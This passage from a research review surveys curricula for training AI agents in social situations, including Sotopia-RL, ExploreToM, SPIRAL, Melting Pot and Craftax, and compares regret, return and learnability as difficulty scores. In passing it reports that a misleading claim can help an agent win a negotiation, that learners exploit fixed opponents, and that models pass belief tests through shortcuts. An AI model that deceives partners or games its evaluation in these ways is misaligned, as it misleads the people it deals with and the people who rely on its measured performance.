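| Level replay, maximum Monte Carlo | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Language model without video | 51% | 0% | 21% |
| Language model with video | 53% | 84% | 76% |

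Video made a large difference with three Stalkers against four Zealots and almost none in the Marines' match. In the last column, its lead over random tasks is uncertain because each method had only five training runs and the margins of error overlap. An earlier search for the best training settings for each line-up produced better results on two of the three, but for each line-up it used about a hundred times as much experience as the whole video-guided curriculum.

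This system comes closest of the three to social difficulty because its agents have to coordinate. But they share one reward and fight opponents that don't learn, so most of the difficulty is strategic. Watching the agents could be more valuable in a social task. If one pair of siblings fights over a toy and another nearly agrees on a swap, both pairs have failed to share it, and only a record of what happened shows which pair is closer. The model would have to recognise the difference, though, and Faldor and colleagues found that the video models available to them in 2024 couldn't reliably detect whether a robot had finished its task.

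### Conversations with hidden goals

Other researchers describe the social situation in text. In Sotopia, two language models play characters who talk to each other, each with a goal that the other can't see. The scenarios involve persuading, negotiating, collaborating or accommodating someone else's wishes. Another model then scores each character on how well it achieved its goal and on six other things, including whether it kept secrets, followed social rules and maintained the relationship.

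Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, trained a small language model on such conversations. A single final score gives little information about which remarks helped, so they have a judge read the whole conversation and give each remark a_t a credit A between 0 and 1. If G is the final score, the reward for that remark is

r_t = G · A(a_t).

A remark with a credit of 0.5 in a conversation that scored 8 gets a reward of 4. The program calculates rewards in the same way for reaching the goal, maintaining the relationship and gaining knowledge, then rescales and averages them. A second model learns to predict that average from the conversation up to that point, and the learner trains on its predictions.

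The model's average goal score on the 14 hardest scenarios was 7.81 when the judge used in training rated each remark after seeing what followed, but only 6.69 when the judge couldn't see what followed. Rewarding only the relationship gave a goal score of 7.24, about the same as rewarding only the goal (7.21). So at least in Sotopia, training the model to get on with people also helped it achieve its goals.

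With GPT-4o as its partner, the trained model scored 7.17 on the hard scenarios, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o in the same role. On the full set of 90 scenarios it scored 8.31, slightly behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 8.42 and a model trained by another method at 8.41. The tasks were clearly social, but there was no curriculum, because the method doesn't make the scenarios harder as the learner improves.

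### Stories about who believes what

Sclar and colleagues' system, ExploreToM, adjusts difficulty to a particular model. A language model supplies plausible characters, places, objects and topics, and a program arranges the events. For example, one character might salt an apple while a second watches in secret and a third is distracted by a phone. The program tracks what each character believes, so it can correctly answer questions such as whether Anne thinks Charles knows the apple is salted.

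To find difficult stories, it adds a few events at a time and favours the partial stories with the lowest value of

f(s) = g(s) + h(s).

Here g(s) is the fraction of questions about story s that the target model answers correctly, and h(s) falls as the story becomes more likely to meet the designer's requirements, such as having three characters. If two stories have the same h(s), but the model answers 40% of the questions correctly for one and 80% for the other, the program will extend the 40% story first.

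The search found types of story on which GPT-4o answered only 9% of questions correctly and Llama-3.1 70B none. Sclar and colleagues also trained a smaller Llama model on 79,700 examples using stories of this kind. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 95% on ToMi, an older test of false belief, and from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM. It improved less on two other tests and not at all on FANToM. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement on FANToM to its much longer texts.

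But many of the hardest questions were not about differing beliefs. GPT-4o scored 37% on questions that had the same answer for every character and 58% on those where the answer depended on the character. The search looked for the model's mistakes, and many of the ones it found were failures to keep track of objects and people. A search for difficulty may therefore favour questions that test tracking over ones that test social understanding, much as a teacher that generates mazes may favour longer corridors. In training, though, the gains on ToMi depended on a large share of the stories containing differing beliefs.

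### Self-play in words

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the situations fixed and lets the opponent improve. One language model plays both sides of three zero-sum games: noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker and a simple negotiation game. Because the first player has an advantage in some games, the program keeps a running average b of the results for each game and role, and reinforces moves according to R − b, where R is the result. If the first player averages 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank to almost nothing.

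Training on all three games raised a small Qwen model's average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 34.0% to 44.5%. Imitating 25,000 expert games raised it only to 39.7%. Practice against a fixed opponent helped at first, but the gains levelled off once the learner found ways to exploit that opponent.

The clearest test of social skill was an unfamiliar game called Truth and Deception. The model's win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 49.6% to 84.0% after training on all three games. But training only on noughts and crosses raised it to 79.9%, nearly as much as training only on negotiation (82.8%). So most of the improvement must have come from something other than practice dealing with people, perhaps better general reasoning or a better grasp of how to play text games.

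### Objections to written situations

A model trained on human text might keep writing the same few scenes. Faldor and colleagues searched online and did not find the same environments as theirs, but they can't rule out that their tasks resemble some in the model's training data. They argue that familiar tasks would still be useful, and children do have the same quarrels many times. A greater danger is that the model judging whether a scene is new may overlook the same things as the model that wrote it. ExploreToM partly avoids this because a program arranges the events, including sequences that a language model might rarely write unprompted.

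Letting a model judge the outcome is also risky. GPT-4o gave Sotopia-RL's conversations an average of 7.81 for reaching the goal, while human judges gave them 5.89. Adding the relationship and knowledge rewards to the goal reward raised GPT-4o's score by 0.60 but the human score by only 0.09. Yu and colleagues reply that the improvement held with five judge models and five partners. Human judges also scored Sotopia-RL higher than an earlier training method (5.89 against 5.41), so the model probably did improve, but GPT-4o's scores overstate the gain.

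A program can sometimes replace the judge, for example to work out who saw an apple being moved, though it can't decide whether an apology was good enough. In a human check of 100 of the answers ExploreToM's program gave about story outlines, people agreed with 99%. Agreement fell to 89% after a language model rewrote the outlines as natural prose.

The talk in these scenes also has no lasting consequences. Yu and colleagues note that a misleading claim can help someone win a negotiation. Such a claim may lower Sotopia's relationship score, but the agent never meets the same partner the next day and is never refused a loan because of it. Defenders could answer that this is a limit of present systems. DiCode already writes each level from an earlier one and a record of how the agent did. A model could similarly use the morning's scene to write an afternoon scene in which the partner remembers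 a broken promise. None of these studies tried this, and someone would have to make sure the partner's behavior fit what had happened earlier.

When the learner is a language model, it may already have the answer from its training text. A model that gives the right answer may still not act on it, like the three-year-olds in the sticker experiment. Sotopia-RL's learner starts by imitating conversations between copies of GPT-4o. Yu and colleagues reply that imitation alone could at best have matched GPT-4o, while their model beat it on the hard scenarios. ExploreToM's results also show that the models of late 2024 still got many questions about beliefs wrong.

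Another solution is to have one kind of system write the situations and a different kind learn from them. DiCode's agent learned only by playing, so the language model's knowledge reached it only through the levels. A similar agent in a social world would have to discover from its partners' reactions that snatching a toy has bad consequences. But it would start without language, so it couldn't take part in the conversations that a language model is best at writing.

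## What do agents trained this way actually learn about others?

Hopes for autocurricula rest partly on the inference that, because other learners are hard to predict, an agent that does well among them must understand them. Critics reply that there are usually simpler ways to do well. A hider inside a locked fort doesn't need to know what the seeker believes, and a cook can do well by keeping out of everyone's way, without knowing what anyone wants. These critics think training mostly improves movement, tool use and counter-moves.

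### How to tell the difference

A girl who always finds her brother at hide-and-seek may have worked out which hiding places he thinks are clever, or she may look in the wardrobe first because he is usually there. That habit fails if she plays with a cousin who hides elsewhere. Researchers test agents with unfamiliar partners to see whether they learned to reason about others or only picked up habits that suit their training partners. A poor result is hard to interpret, though, because unfamiliar partners also create unfamiliar physical situations, such as an onion on an unusual counter in *OvercookedV2*.

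A stricter test keeps the partner's movements the same and changes what the partner wants or knows. Suppose a girl hides a biscuit under one of two upturned bowls. On some days her brother watches her hide it, and on others he is in the garden. Afterwards he stands looking at the bowls in the same way each time. If she guards the biscuit only on the days he watched, she must be using something about his past. She might still be following a simple rule about who was in the room. To rule that out, an experimenter could let him learn about the biscuit in other ways, such as from a friend.

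With artificial agents, researchers can also examine the network itself. A linear probe is a simple statistical model that predicts one fact, such as whether the partner has seen the biscuit, from the activity of the agent's network. If it succeeds, the network contains that information, but the agent may not use it. Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, therefore recommend removing the part of the network that seems to hold the information. An agent that can still do the task was probably using a shortcut, or didn't need that part. A probe can also succeed by detecting only where the partner is standing, so it is most informative when two partners move alike but know different things.

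### Familiar places, unfamiliar people

Melting Pot is the main test of how agents deal with strangers. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) call the physical part of a game, including its map, objects and rules, the substrate. Agents may train on the substrate for as long as their designers like. In the test, some of the other players come from a background population that the agents have never met. A substrate and a background population together make a scenario. Since the agents already know the substrate, it is mainly the other players that are new to them.

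The designers trained most of these background players by rewarding the desired behaviour, and sometimes used a short script to switch between several learned behaviours. In a game called Clean Up, players earn reward by eating berries, but the berries grow poorly if nobody cleans the river, and cleaning earns no reward. One background player cleans only when others are cleaning, and an agent that trained with players who always clean has never encountered this behaviour.

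When the tested agents outnumber the strangers, the scenario tests whether their way of living together survives a few newcomers. The agents may have to adopt a local convention if the strangers are in the majority. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a berry garden where fruit ripens faster if most plants are the same colour. Four visitors who prefer red berries join twelve residents who plant green ones, and the visitors have to accept the green convention. Another kind of scenario fills every place with copies of a single agent to show what happens if everyone behaves that way.

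An agent's score is the average return of the tested agents, excluding the background players, so good behaviour towards strangers counts only if it raises that average.

Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three standard methods in 21 games and tested them in about 85 scenarios. Each method had a selfish version and, except in zero-sum games, a prosocial one in which the agents shared their rewards. In Stag Hunt, cooperation brings the highest reward but is risky if the other player doesn't join in. Prosocial agents trained with two of the methods did about as well as the selfish ones in training, but with strangers they scored closer to an agent acting at random. They had met only cooperators, so they had never learned to deal with a defector. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random. These results suggest that the reward and the choice of training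 partners limit what agents learn, since no fixed degree of generosity suited both games. Leibo and colleagues conclude that a good agent would have to adjust its generosity to the situation.

In one cooking scenario in the 2022 version, an agent acting at random earned more than any trained agent, because it stayed out of the way of competent cooks while the trained agents interfered with them. In 2021, the agents had not learned to cook even with familiar partners. Agents in the simpler kitchens described earlier did learn, which suggests that the learning methods limited the agents here.

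To estimate the best possible scores, Leibo and colleagues trained agents against the same background players used in the test. In some competitive games, these agents did worse than agents that had trained only with each other. The background players were too strong for beginners, while agents that trained together always had opponents at about their own level. This supports the claim that autocurricula teach strategic skill that carries over to unfamiliar opponents.

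Melting Pot 2.0 has over 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. Trained agents scored close to random in the cooking games, the rock-paper-scissors games and Capture the Flag. In most others they did better than random but left a lot of room for improvement. Agapiou and colleagues didn't tune the methods carefully and warn against treating the results as definitive.

The scores can also mislead. They run from 0 for the worst agent in a scenario to 1 for the best:

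score = (R − R_worst) / (R_best − R_worst).

Suppose the random agent earns −100, the best agent earns 2 and a trained agent earns 0. On a scale where the random agent scores 0 and the best agent scores 1, the trained agent scores 0.98, although it may never have cooperated. Something similar happened in a game called Coins, where the scores looked excellent but none of the agents had learned to cooperate.

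*Melting Pot Contest* describes a 2023 competition that Trivedi, Khan and colleagues organised on cooperating with unfamiliar partners when interests are mixed. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* compares the earnings of the top 12 teams' agents with those of the background players, and argues that the comparison supports using other measures of cooperation as well. *Beyond the high score* (2025) uses the entries' scores and the demands of each scenario to estimate each entry's cooperative abilities. A contest score above 1 means that an entry beat the best earlier agent, but it is weak evidence of how the entry's partners fared. In the 2021 tests, background players earned more on average alongside prosocial agents, so the agents that were easiest to exploit were often the ones whose partners earned the most.

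Later researchers have not always tested agents with unfamiliar partners. *CoDreamer* (2024) trains and tests agents only on the original games. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trains on five games and tests on a sixth. The contest's successor for language-model agents, described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), keeps the original aim of testing whether agents still cooperate in new situations with unfamiliar partners.

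### The argument from shortcuts

Aru and colleagues doubt that success at a social task shows social understanding. Training rewards an agent for completing the task, and if there is a way to do that without considering anyone's thoughts, the agent may find it. They list several experiments in which this could have happened:

| Task | What researchers hoped the agent would learn | Possible shortcut |
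|---|---|---|
| Take food only when a dominant agent can't see it | The dominant agent's point of view | Combine both agents' positions and directions with the food's position |
| Predict where someone with a false belief will go | What that individual believes | Use distances and positions |
| Decide whether to cooperate in a repeated game | The other player's strategy | Copy the other player's last move |
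| Spread out with two partners to cover three landmarks | Where each partner intends to go | Use the starting arrangement |
| Give hints in the card game Hanabi | What partners believe about each other's beliefs | Use statistical regularities in play |

The food task comes from *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020), which modelled it on experiments with chimpanzees. As a person would, the trained agent went for the food when the dominant agent wasn't watching and avoided it otherwise. But a geometric rule would produce the same behaviour without any concept of seeing.

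Aru and colleagues describe these as potential shortcuts and do not claim that the agents used them. They also point out that researchers have long argued about whether chimpanzees and infants pass such tests by reading simple cues, and that adults use rules of thumb when they are busy. Using a shortcut therefore doesn't distinguish a machine from a person. But adults can also reason explicitly about what someone else believes when a rule of thumb fails, and it is an open question whether the agents can do anything similar.

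Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, propose that researchers should not credit a system with a high-level ability if shortcut learning adequately explains the result. This is a sensible default, but an experimenter who has thought of a possible shortcut still has to check whether the agent used it.

One problem is that agents often train on the same task used to test them. In the classic false-belief test, a doll called Sally hides a marble and leaves, another doll moves it, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Children learn about beliefs in everyday life, and the test only measures what they have learned. Aru and colleagues therefore put their hope in open-ended worlds, where agents cooperate and compete in many different situations. They call XLand a promising place to look, but say that nobody knows whether its agents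 have learned any theory of mind.

Aru and colleagues don't expect theory of mind to appear just because the world is large enough. Human infants have inborn tendencies to attend to faces, speech, hands and the direction of a gaze, and Aru and colleagues think agents may need similar biases. They may also need language. An agent could learn about desires by watching, because a desire is often visible in what someone does. It is much harder to learn this way that people can feel one thing and show another, because the behaviour hides the feeling. If this is right, agents in worlds without any form of speech could learn only the easier steps of Wellman and Liu's scale. Aru and colleagues suggest that those steps might themselves serve as a curriculum.

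### Experiments on goals and beliefs

A network trained to predict what other agents will do can learn to predict behaviour that depends on a false belief. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained an observer network to do this by watching other agents. It learned general expectations about agents and formed a summary of each individual from a few observations. When the agents could see only part of their world, it learned implicitly that they could be mistaken about the rest. *Knowing me, knowing you* notes that this took a very large amount of training data, and Aru and colleagues suspect that distances and positions could again have been enough to make these predictions.

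If the observer did learn about beliefs, the capacity of neural networks is probably not what limits agents trained with autocurricula. The observer was rewarded directly for predicting others, whereas a hider or a cook benefits from good predictions only when they change what it should do, which may be rare. The Capture the Flag agents' networks did contain information about a teammate's situation, such as whether it had the flag, but this is different from information about the teammate's intentions.

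Shortcuts can also reduce accuracy. *Knowing me, knowing you* cites earlier work in which models that inferred mental states directly from visible cues predicted less accurately than models that reasoned about those states. An environment that heavily penalized such errors might therefore favour real understanding.

Language models raise the same doubt. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found that spurious cues alone could give up to 99% accuracy on theory-of-mind tasks. Questions about beliefs were especially vulnerable, because a reader can often answer them by tracking where things are, while questions about intentions usually require more. Training gains on false-belief stories, such as those reported for ExploreToM, therefore need checking with other kinds of question. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*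 (2025) cites evidence that small changes to such tasks can sharply reduce accuracy.

Researchers could adapt better tests from psychology. *Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2021) reviews 21 tasks used to study humans and other animals and explains how to turn them into environments for artificial agents. Its worked example is the competition for food that Labash and colleagues also used.

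### Company in an open world

Two projects from 2025 put several agents into versions of Craftax, the survival game in which DiCode's agents trained. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025) asked whether a learner would benefit from living alongside an expert. Four agents share a world with 22 achievements, such as placing a table or making a pickaxe, and each agent earns reward for its own progress and health. The measure of what a learner gains from the expert is

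CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E.

E is the expert's average number of achievements. A_full is the learner's average when it can see the expert throughout, and A_half is its average when it can see the expert only for the first 50 steps of each episode. A_solo is the learner's average when the expert is present but invisible, so the learner can still use the expert's tools.

Learners averaged 15.44 achievements without seeing the expert, 14.44 when they saw it throughout and 14.68 when they saw it for 50 steps. The resulting score was −0.056, with a margin of error of 0.083. Also training the learner to predict what it would see of the other players raised the score to −0.010. Ye and colleagues conclude that existing methods give agents little ability to learn from others.

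The experiment can't support much of a conclusion, mainly because the expert was weak, averaging only 15.84 achievements. Even a learner that matched it would have scored about 0.025, less than a third of the margin of error. A fair test would need an expert that can do things the learner rarely discovers alone.

Agents that all started as beginners had overall scores similar to those of agents living alone, but they reached some of the harder achievements more often, including placing furnaces and collecting coal. When they used a crafting table, it was their own less than 10% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if they had picked one of the four agents' tables at random. Building a second table earns no reward, so it makes sense to use another agent's. But a table works the same whatever its maker wanted or knew, so by the rough test of replacing the partner, this benefit is physical.

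Ye and colleagues also changed the rewards. When agents earned 1 for attacking another player and lost 0.5 for being attacked, they stayed further apart and reached fewer achievements. An attack earned as much as a new achievement, so the agents may have spent their time fighting. The result therefore doesn't show that competition generally fails to produce complex skills. A shared reward also lowered achievements, probably because it made it harder for each agent to learn which of its own actions had helped. A bonus for staying close brought the agents together, but they explored less and earned less from the game. In all these cases, the reward was at least part of the problem because it gave the agents little reason to learn from their neighbours.

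*Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) builds on the full, nine-level version of Craftax. In its basic environment, agents earned less than 15% of the available reward. As the number of agents grew, returns fell, especially when agents shared rewards, and each agent collected less food, water and stone.

The cooperative version makes agents depend on one another. Only the Forager can gather food and water, only the Miner can make pickaxes, and only the Warrior can make stone swords. The Warrior also does more damage in a fight. An agent can broadcast a request for a resource, which another agent can supply within the next ten steps. Agents trained by MAPPO, a method that uses information from all the players during training, traded the most, and their Warriors learned to make swords with stone from the Miner. But MAPPO had the lowest final return of the three methods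 tested.

Most fully trained agents died of thirst or hunger. When Al Omari and colleagues added a reward of 0.1 for each unit of food or water gained and a penalty of 0.1 for each unit lost, the agents did noticeably better. So the apparent poor cooperation was partly due to the learning algorithm failing to connect a drink now with survival much later. Increasing training from one billion steps to five billion raised the return by only 2% of the maximum, and fewer than 2% of episodes reached the third level.

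The environment required the agents to cooperate, but they needed little understanding of each other to do so. The Miner doesn't have to work out what the Warrior needs, because the request is part of its observations. It also has no reason to refuse, because the two share a reward.

### What the earlier systems trained

In hide-and-seek, the agents solved strategic problems mostly by physical means and had little need to consider what a seeker knew or wanted. XLand combined physical and strategic difficulty and hid other players' goals, but its agents failed to lead a follower, which suggests that they learned little about the social part. The shared kitchens were mostly a physical and strategic challenge, with a modest social element when a partner followed a convention that the learner had to discover.

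### Strategy as a stepping stone

Defenders of autocurricula can accept all this and reply that strategy may have to come first. Nicholas Humphrey proposed in 1976 that primates evolved their intellect largely to deal with one another, and Leibo and colleagues described a similar idea in their original paper, an arms race in manipulation. Agapiou and colleagues also think that humans stand out mainly for their social abilities, since our perception, memory and planning are unremarkable for a mammal of our size. The chimpanzee experiments offer some support, because subordinate animals competing with a dominant one for food behaved as if they knew what it could see. Taking another's perspective may therefore first become useful in rivalry.

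This is a reasonable account of how social understanding might begin, but one important difference is that primates' alliances are less fixed than the agents'. A chimpanzee's rival for food today may be an ally in a fight tomorrow, so anything it learns about him has many uses. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek, seekers worked with other seekers but never with a hider during a game. Primates may also have started with inborn biases that made it easier to learn from such encounters.

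If the reply is right, agents that have competed for a long time should learn to get along with strangers faster than beginners given the same further training. Baker and colleagues tried their hide-and-seek agents only on single-player tasks, so their results don't test this. Melting Pot could be used to test it by training some agents in its competitive games first and then moving them to Clean Up or the berry garden. There is reason for caution, since practice at building forts didn't even help the hide-and-seek agents build shelters.

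## Can the difficulty of a social situation be measured and graded?

If competition prepares agents for cooperation, as some defenders of autocurricula suggest, a training program still needs a score to decide when to move an agent from one to the other and which situation to use next. A teacher program can pick situations where the agent gets the least reward (low return), falls furthest short of the best reward it could get (high regret), or succeeds about half the time (high learnability). Choosing by regret and choosing by learnability have both produced good results in mazes. Two small games show what can go wrong with such scores when the other player has its own interests.

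### Two hunters

In Stag Hunt, each player chooses between a stag, which takes two players to catch, and a hare, which one player can catch alone. The agent's payoff comes first.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Agent hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Suppose the partner always hunts hare. The agent can earn 3 by doing the same, or nothing by hunting the stag alone. Hunting hare is therefore its best response and leaves it with zero regret. A teacher that selects by regret will treat the situation as mastered, although both players could earn 4 by hunting the stag together.

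An agent that hunts hare has positive regret only when its partner is already fairly likely to hunt stag. If the partner hunts stag with probability q, the agent would earn 4q on average by joining him, which exceeds the 3 it gets from hare only when q is above 75%. Its regret is therefore zero with a partner who hunts stag 70% of the time, and only 0.2 with one who does so 80% of the time.

The problem is worse when the co-players are saved copies of the learner, as in MAESTRO. If the learner settled on hunting hares early, its copies hunt hares too, so every pairing has zero regret and the curriculum stops. This can happen because Stag Hunt has a good equilibrium and a worse one, and an agent in either has zero regret. Samvelyan and colleagues limit MAESTRO's guarantees to two-player zero-sum games, where an agent can't get stuck in a worse equilibrium because every equilibrium gives a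 player the same return.

The problem arises partly because the partner never reacts. Suppose instead that the two hunt together ten times, and the partner hunts hare first and then copies the agent's previous choice. An agent that always hunts hare earns 30. One that always hunts stag earns nothing in the first hunt and 4 in each of the other nine, or 36 in total. The hare hunter now has a regret of 6, so the teacher would select this partner, and the agent could learn that it earns more by hunting stag before its partner does.

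### A partner who always defects

The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same structure as the quarrel over the toy in the first section. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. Against a partner that always defects, the agent can earn at most 1, by defecting too. A teacher that selects partners for low returns will keep choosing this one, even though the agent has nothing left to learn from it.

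The table compares three partners over ten rounds for an agent that always defects. The last column gives the joint shortfall, which is the most the two players could earn together (60) minus what they earn.

| Partner | Agent's return | Best possible return | Regret | Joint shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 10 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Cooperates first, then copies the agent's last move | 14 | 32 | 18 | 37 |
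| Always cooperates | 50 | 50 | 0 | 10 |

The agent can learn the most from the second partner, because he rewards cooperation and punishes defection. A teacher looking for high regret would choose him, while one looking for low returns would choose the first. But regret is also zero with the third partner, whom the agent exploits in every round, and only the joint shortfall reveals that problem.

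Measuring against the best joint outcome also fixes the Stag Hunt case. Two hare hunters earn 6 together when they could earn 8, so the situation no longer counts as mastered. But the agent can't reach 8 alone, and if it hunts stag while its partner hunts hare, their total falls to 3. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a teacher that selects the largest joint shortfall again picks the partner who always defects. Training the agent to reduce this shortfall would teach it to let others exploit it, because always cooperating would cut the shortfall from 40 to 10 while giving the defector 50 and the agent nothing.

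### Return instead of regret in the kitchen

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) adapts MAESTRO to the cooking game *Overcooked*, where players share every reward, and tests return against regret. The paper argues that regret suits zero-sum contests, while in a cooperative game the return directly shows how well two players work together. A program generated 6,000 kitchens and checked that the cooks could reach every pot, plate and onion. It then favoured the combinations of kitchen and partner in which the learner earned the least. The partners were frozen copies of the learner from earlier in training.

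The researchers paired the agents with a program that imitates human players and tested them in five unfamiliar kitchens. In all five, their method did better than MAESTRO, level replay and random selection, and switching level replay from regret to return improved its results. Twenty people then played with the agents. The new method's agents scored highest in every kitchen except the hardest, and people rated them the most collaborative and liked playing with them most.

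The comparison is weaker evidence against regret than it looks, because the program estimated regret by positive value loss, which Rutherford and colleagues had found gives high priority to levels an agent has already mastered. The stored kitchens fit that explanation, since the share of easy kitchens grew during training under MAESTRO, while the share of very hard ones grew under the new method. When players share every reward, exact regret is what the team loses because the learner isn't the best possible partner for the cook it is paired with, so it does measure coordination. The study shows that return can beat a poor estimate of regret, at least in games where nobody gains from a partner's failure.

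Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that the usual estimates of regret still fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem grows with the size of the environment. They propose a new estimate that does better. They focus particularly on environments where a small subset of the possible settings requires a much more complex policy. Social situations are probably like this, since most of what a program can vary in a playroom would not affect a quarrel.

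Selecting by low return also has the weakness that the Prisoner's Dilemma suggests. You and colleagues acknowledge that their method selects some pairs that are "too challenging for the agent to learn effectively", and they plan to look for a score closer to learnability. They limited the problem by checking the kitchens and using partners that had been trained to cook. Wang and colleagues, who developed ROTATE, compared it with a method that lacked the second safeguard and generated teammates with whom the current learner would earn as little as possible. This method did best of all in the kitchen where each cook can work alone, but it was the weakest of the comparison methods in the two tasks where players must coordinate to earn anything.

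For a similar reason, Wang and colleagues decided against training ROTATE's learner mainly with its worst teammates. They worried that the program would concentrate on teammates whose conventions clash, and that learning would then stall.

### Counting successes

Selecting situations by learnability excludes hopeless partners, because learnability is zero when the agent never succeeds with a partner. But somebody has to define success. In Stag Hunt, an agent that always hunts hare succeeds every time if success means earning at least 3, and never if it means earning 4. Learnability is zero in both cases, so the situation drops out of the curriculum.

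Learnability also suits the physics puzzles of Matthews and colleagues better than it suits interactions with other people, because the puzzles involve no chance and end in clear success or failure. A partner who sometimes shares and sometimes refuses makes the game partly random from the agent's point of view, even if the room and the toys behave predictably.

With several learners, the program also has to combine their results. Rutherford and colleagues tested four simulated robots that shared a space while each steered to its own goal. They scored a level by adding up the robots' learnability,

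Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i),

where p_i is robot i's success rate. Their method did significantly better than the established ones, none of which beat random selection. The robots had to avoid each other, but one robot reaching its goal didn't prevent another from reaching its own.

Children often want the same thing, and then the sum can be misleading. Suppose a brother and sister play four games in which each succeeds by getting a turn with a toy.

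| Game | Sister's success rate | Brother's success rate | Sum | Learnability of both succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of them grabs the toy, each equally often | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Half the time they agree to take turns, and otherwise neither gets it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The brother always gets it | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| They always take turns | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The sum gives an even fight the same score as cooperation that the children have half learned. It also gives a game that a brother always wins the same score as one where the pair has nothing left to learn. The last column, which counts only the times when both succeed, separates the first two games but not the last two. It also assigns zero to the even fight, where most parents would want the learning to start. A program could add easier steps, such as rewarding a shorter fight, but then a designer is grading the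 situation by hand.

### When the partner is learning too

A score also goes out of date if the partner learns. Suppose a girl and her brother share a toy in half of their games on Monday and nine tenths on Friday. She may have become better at asking, or he may have become more patient. Her success rate would rise either way, so a program that relies on it might move her to a harder playmate before she has learned anything.

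In contests, Samvelyan and colleagues avoid this problem by freezing the co-players. A program could similarly test who improved by pairing the sister, as she is on Friday, with a copy of the brother saved on Monday. If she still succeeds only half the time, the brother did most of the learning.

Freezing the partner has a drawback in a social curriculum, though. A frozen partner with memory can respond within a game, like the hunter who copies the agent's last choice, but he can't come to trust the learner over a week. To grade the skill of winning someone's trust, the program has to score a relationship while both sides are changing it.

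### Following an expert

The strongest evidence that a program can grade social difficulty comes from *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), in which Google DeepMind trained an agent to learn from an expert during a single episode. The agent moves around a 3D world with hills and obstacles. It gets a reward of 1 for each coloured sphere it visits in the right order and loses 1 for each mistake. The order changes every episode and is hidden from the agent. An order and its reverse both work, so a random guess is right one time in three with four spheres and one time in twelve with five. A scripted expert that knows the order goes round the spheres, disappearing and reappearing along the way. The agent gets no reward for following the expert.

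The program measured how much the agent gained from the expert's presence, using the same score that Ye and colleagues later used in Craftax. An agent that ignores the expert scores about 0. One that follows perfectly but remembers nothing scores 0.75, because it earns as much as the expert while the expert is there and nothing after the expert leaves. An agent that follows the expert and then continues correctly on its own scores about 1.

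The program used this score to adjust the difficulty. It began with small, simple worlds and kept a range for each of seven parameters, including the size of the world, the roughness of the ground and the number of obstacles. It widened the ranges when the score rose above an upper threshold and narrowed them when the score fell below a lower one. This kept the score mostly between 0.75 and 0.85. An earlier paper from the same project, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), explains that the parameters also included the expert's speed and how often it disappeared, so the expert became less reliable as the agent improved.

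To test whether the adjustment mattered, Bhoopchand and colleagues (2022) trained two other kinds of agent without it, one on worlds drawn evenly from the full range of difficulty and the other only on worlds as hard as those at the end of the adjusted curriculum. Across ten training runs of each kind, the agents with the adjusted curriculum had significantly higher returns and learned significantly more from the expert in complex worlds. The agents trained on the full range matched them only on some tasks, and those trained only on hard worlds barely learned.

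In a small, empty world, however, agents learned to follow and remember without any adjustment. With more training, they learned to find the order by trial and error and no longer needed the expert, so the score fell back towards 0. In a similar experiment that adjusted only the size of the world, the score stayed above 0.7. Bhoopchand and colleagues therefore describe the adjustment as a way to maintain learning from others, which they say can start without it. In complex worlds, the adjustment appears to have been necessary both to start this learning and to maintain it.

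Adjustment wasn't enough by itself either. In simpler worlds, agents earned nothing if they lacked memory, an expert, or extra training in predicting the expert's position. The need for that training gives some support to the developmental view, since the training builds in an interest in others that babies seem to have from the start.

Trained agents copied the expert. In 1,000 trials, every complete circuit an agent made went in the direction the expert had shown, although the reverse would have earned just as much reward. But when the expert demonstrated a wrong order, the agent followed that too, and kept to it after the expert had gone. The curriculum had varied how fast the expert moved and when it disappeared, but not whether it demonstrated the right order. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with a variety of experts, including some with different goals, so that agents learn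 whom to copy.

### Comparison with a human tutor

Bhoopchand and colleagues liken their adjustment of difficulty to Vygotsky's zone of proximal development. The analogy fits better than it usually does, because their score compares the agent's performance with help to its performance alone.

Suppose the expert earns 20 in an episode and two agents each earn 2 alone. With the expert there throughout, the first earns 18 and the second 4. With the expert there for half the episode, they earn 16 and 3. Their scores are then

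½ × (18 − 2)/20 + ½ × (16 − 2)/20 = 0.75 and ½ × (4 − 2)/20 + ½ × (3 − 2)/20 = 0.075.

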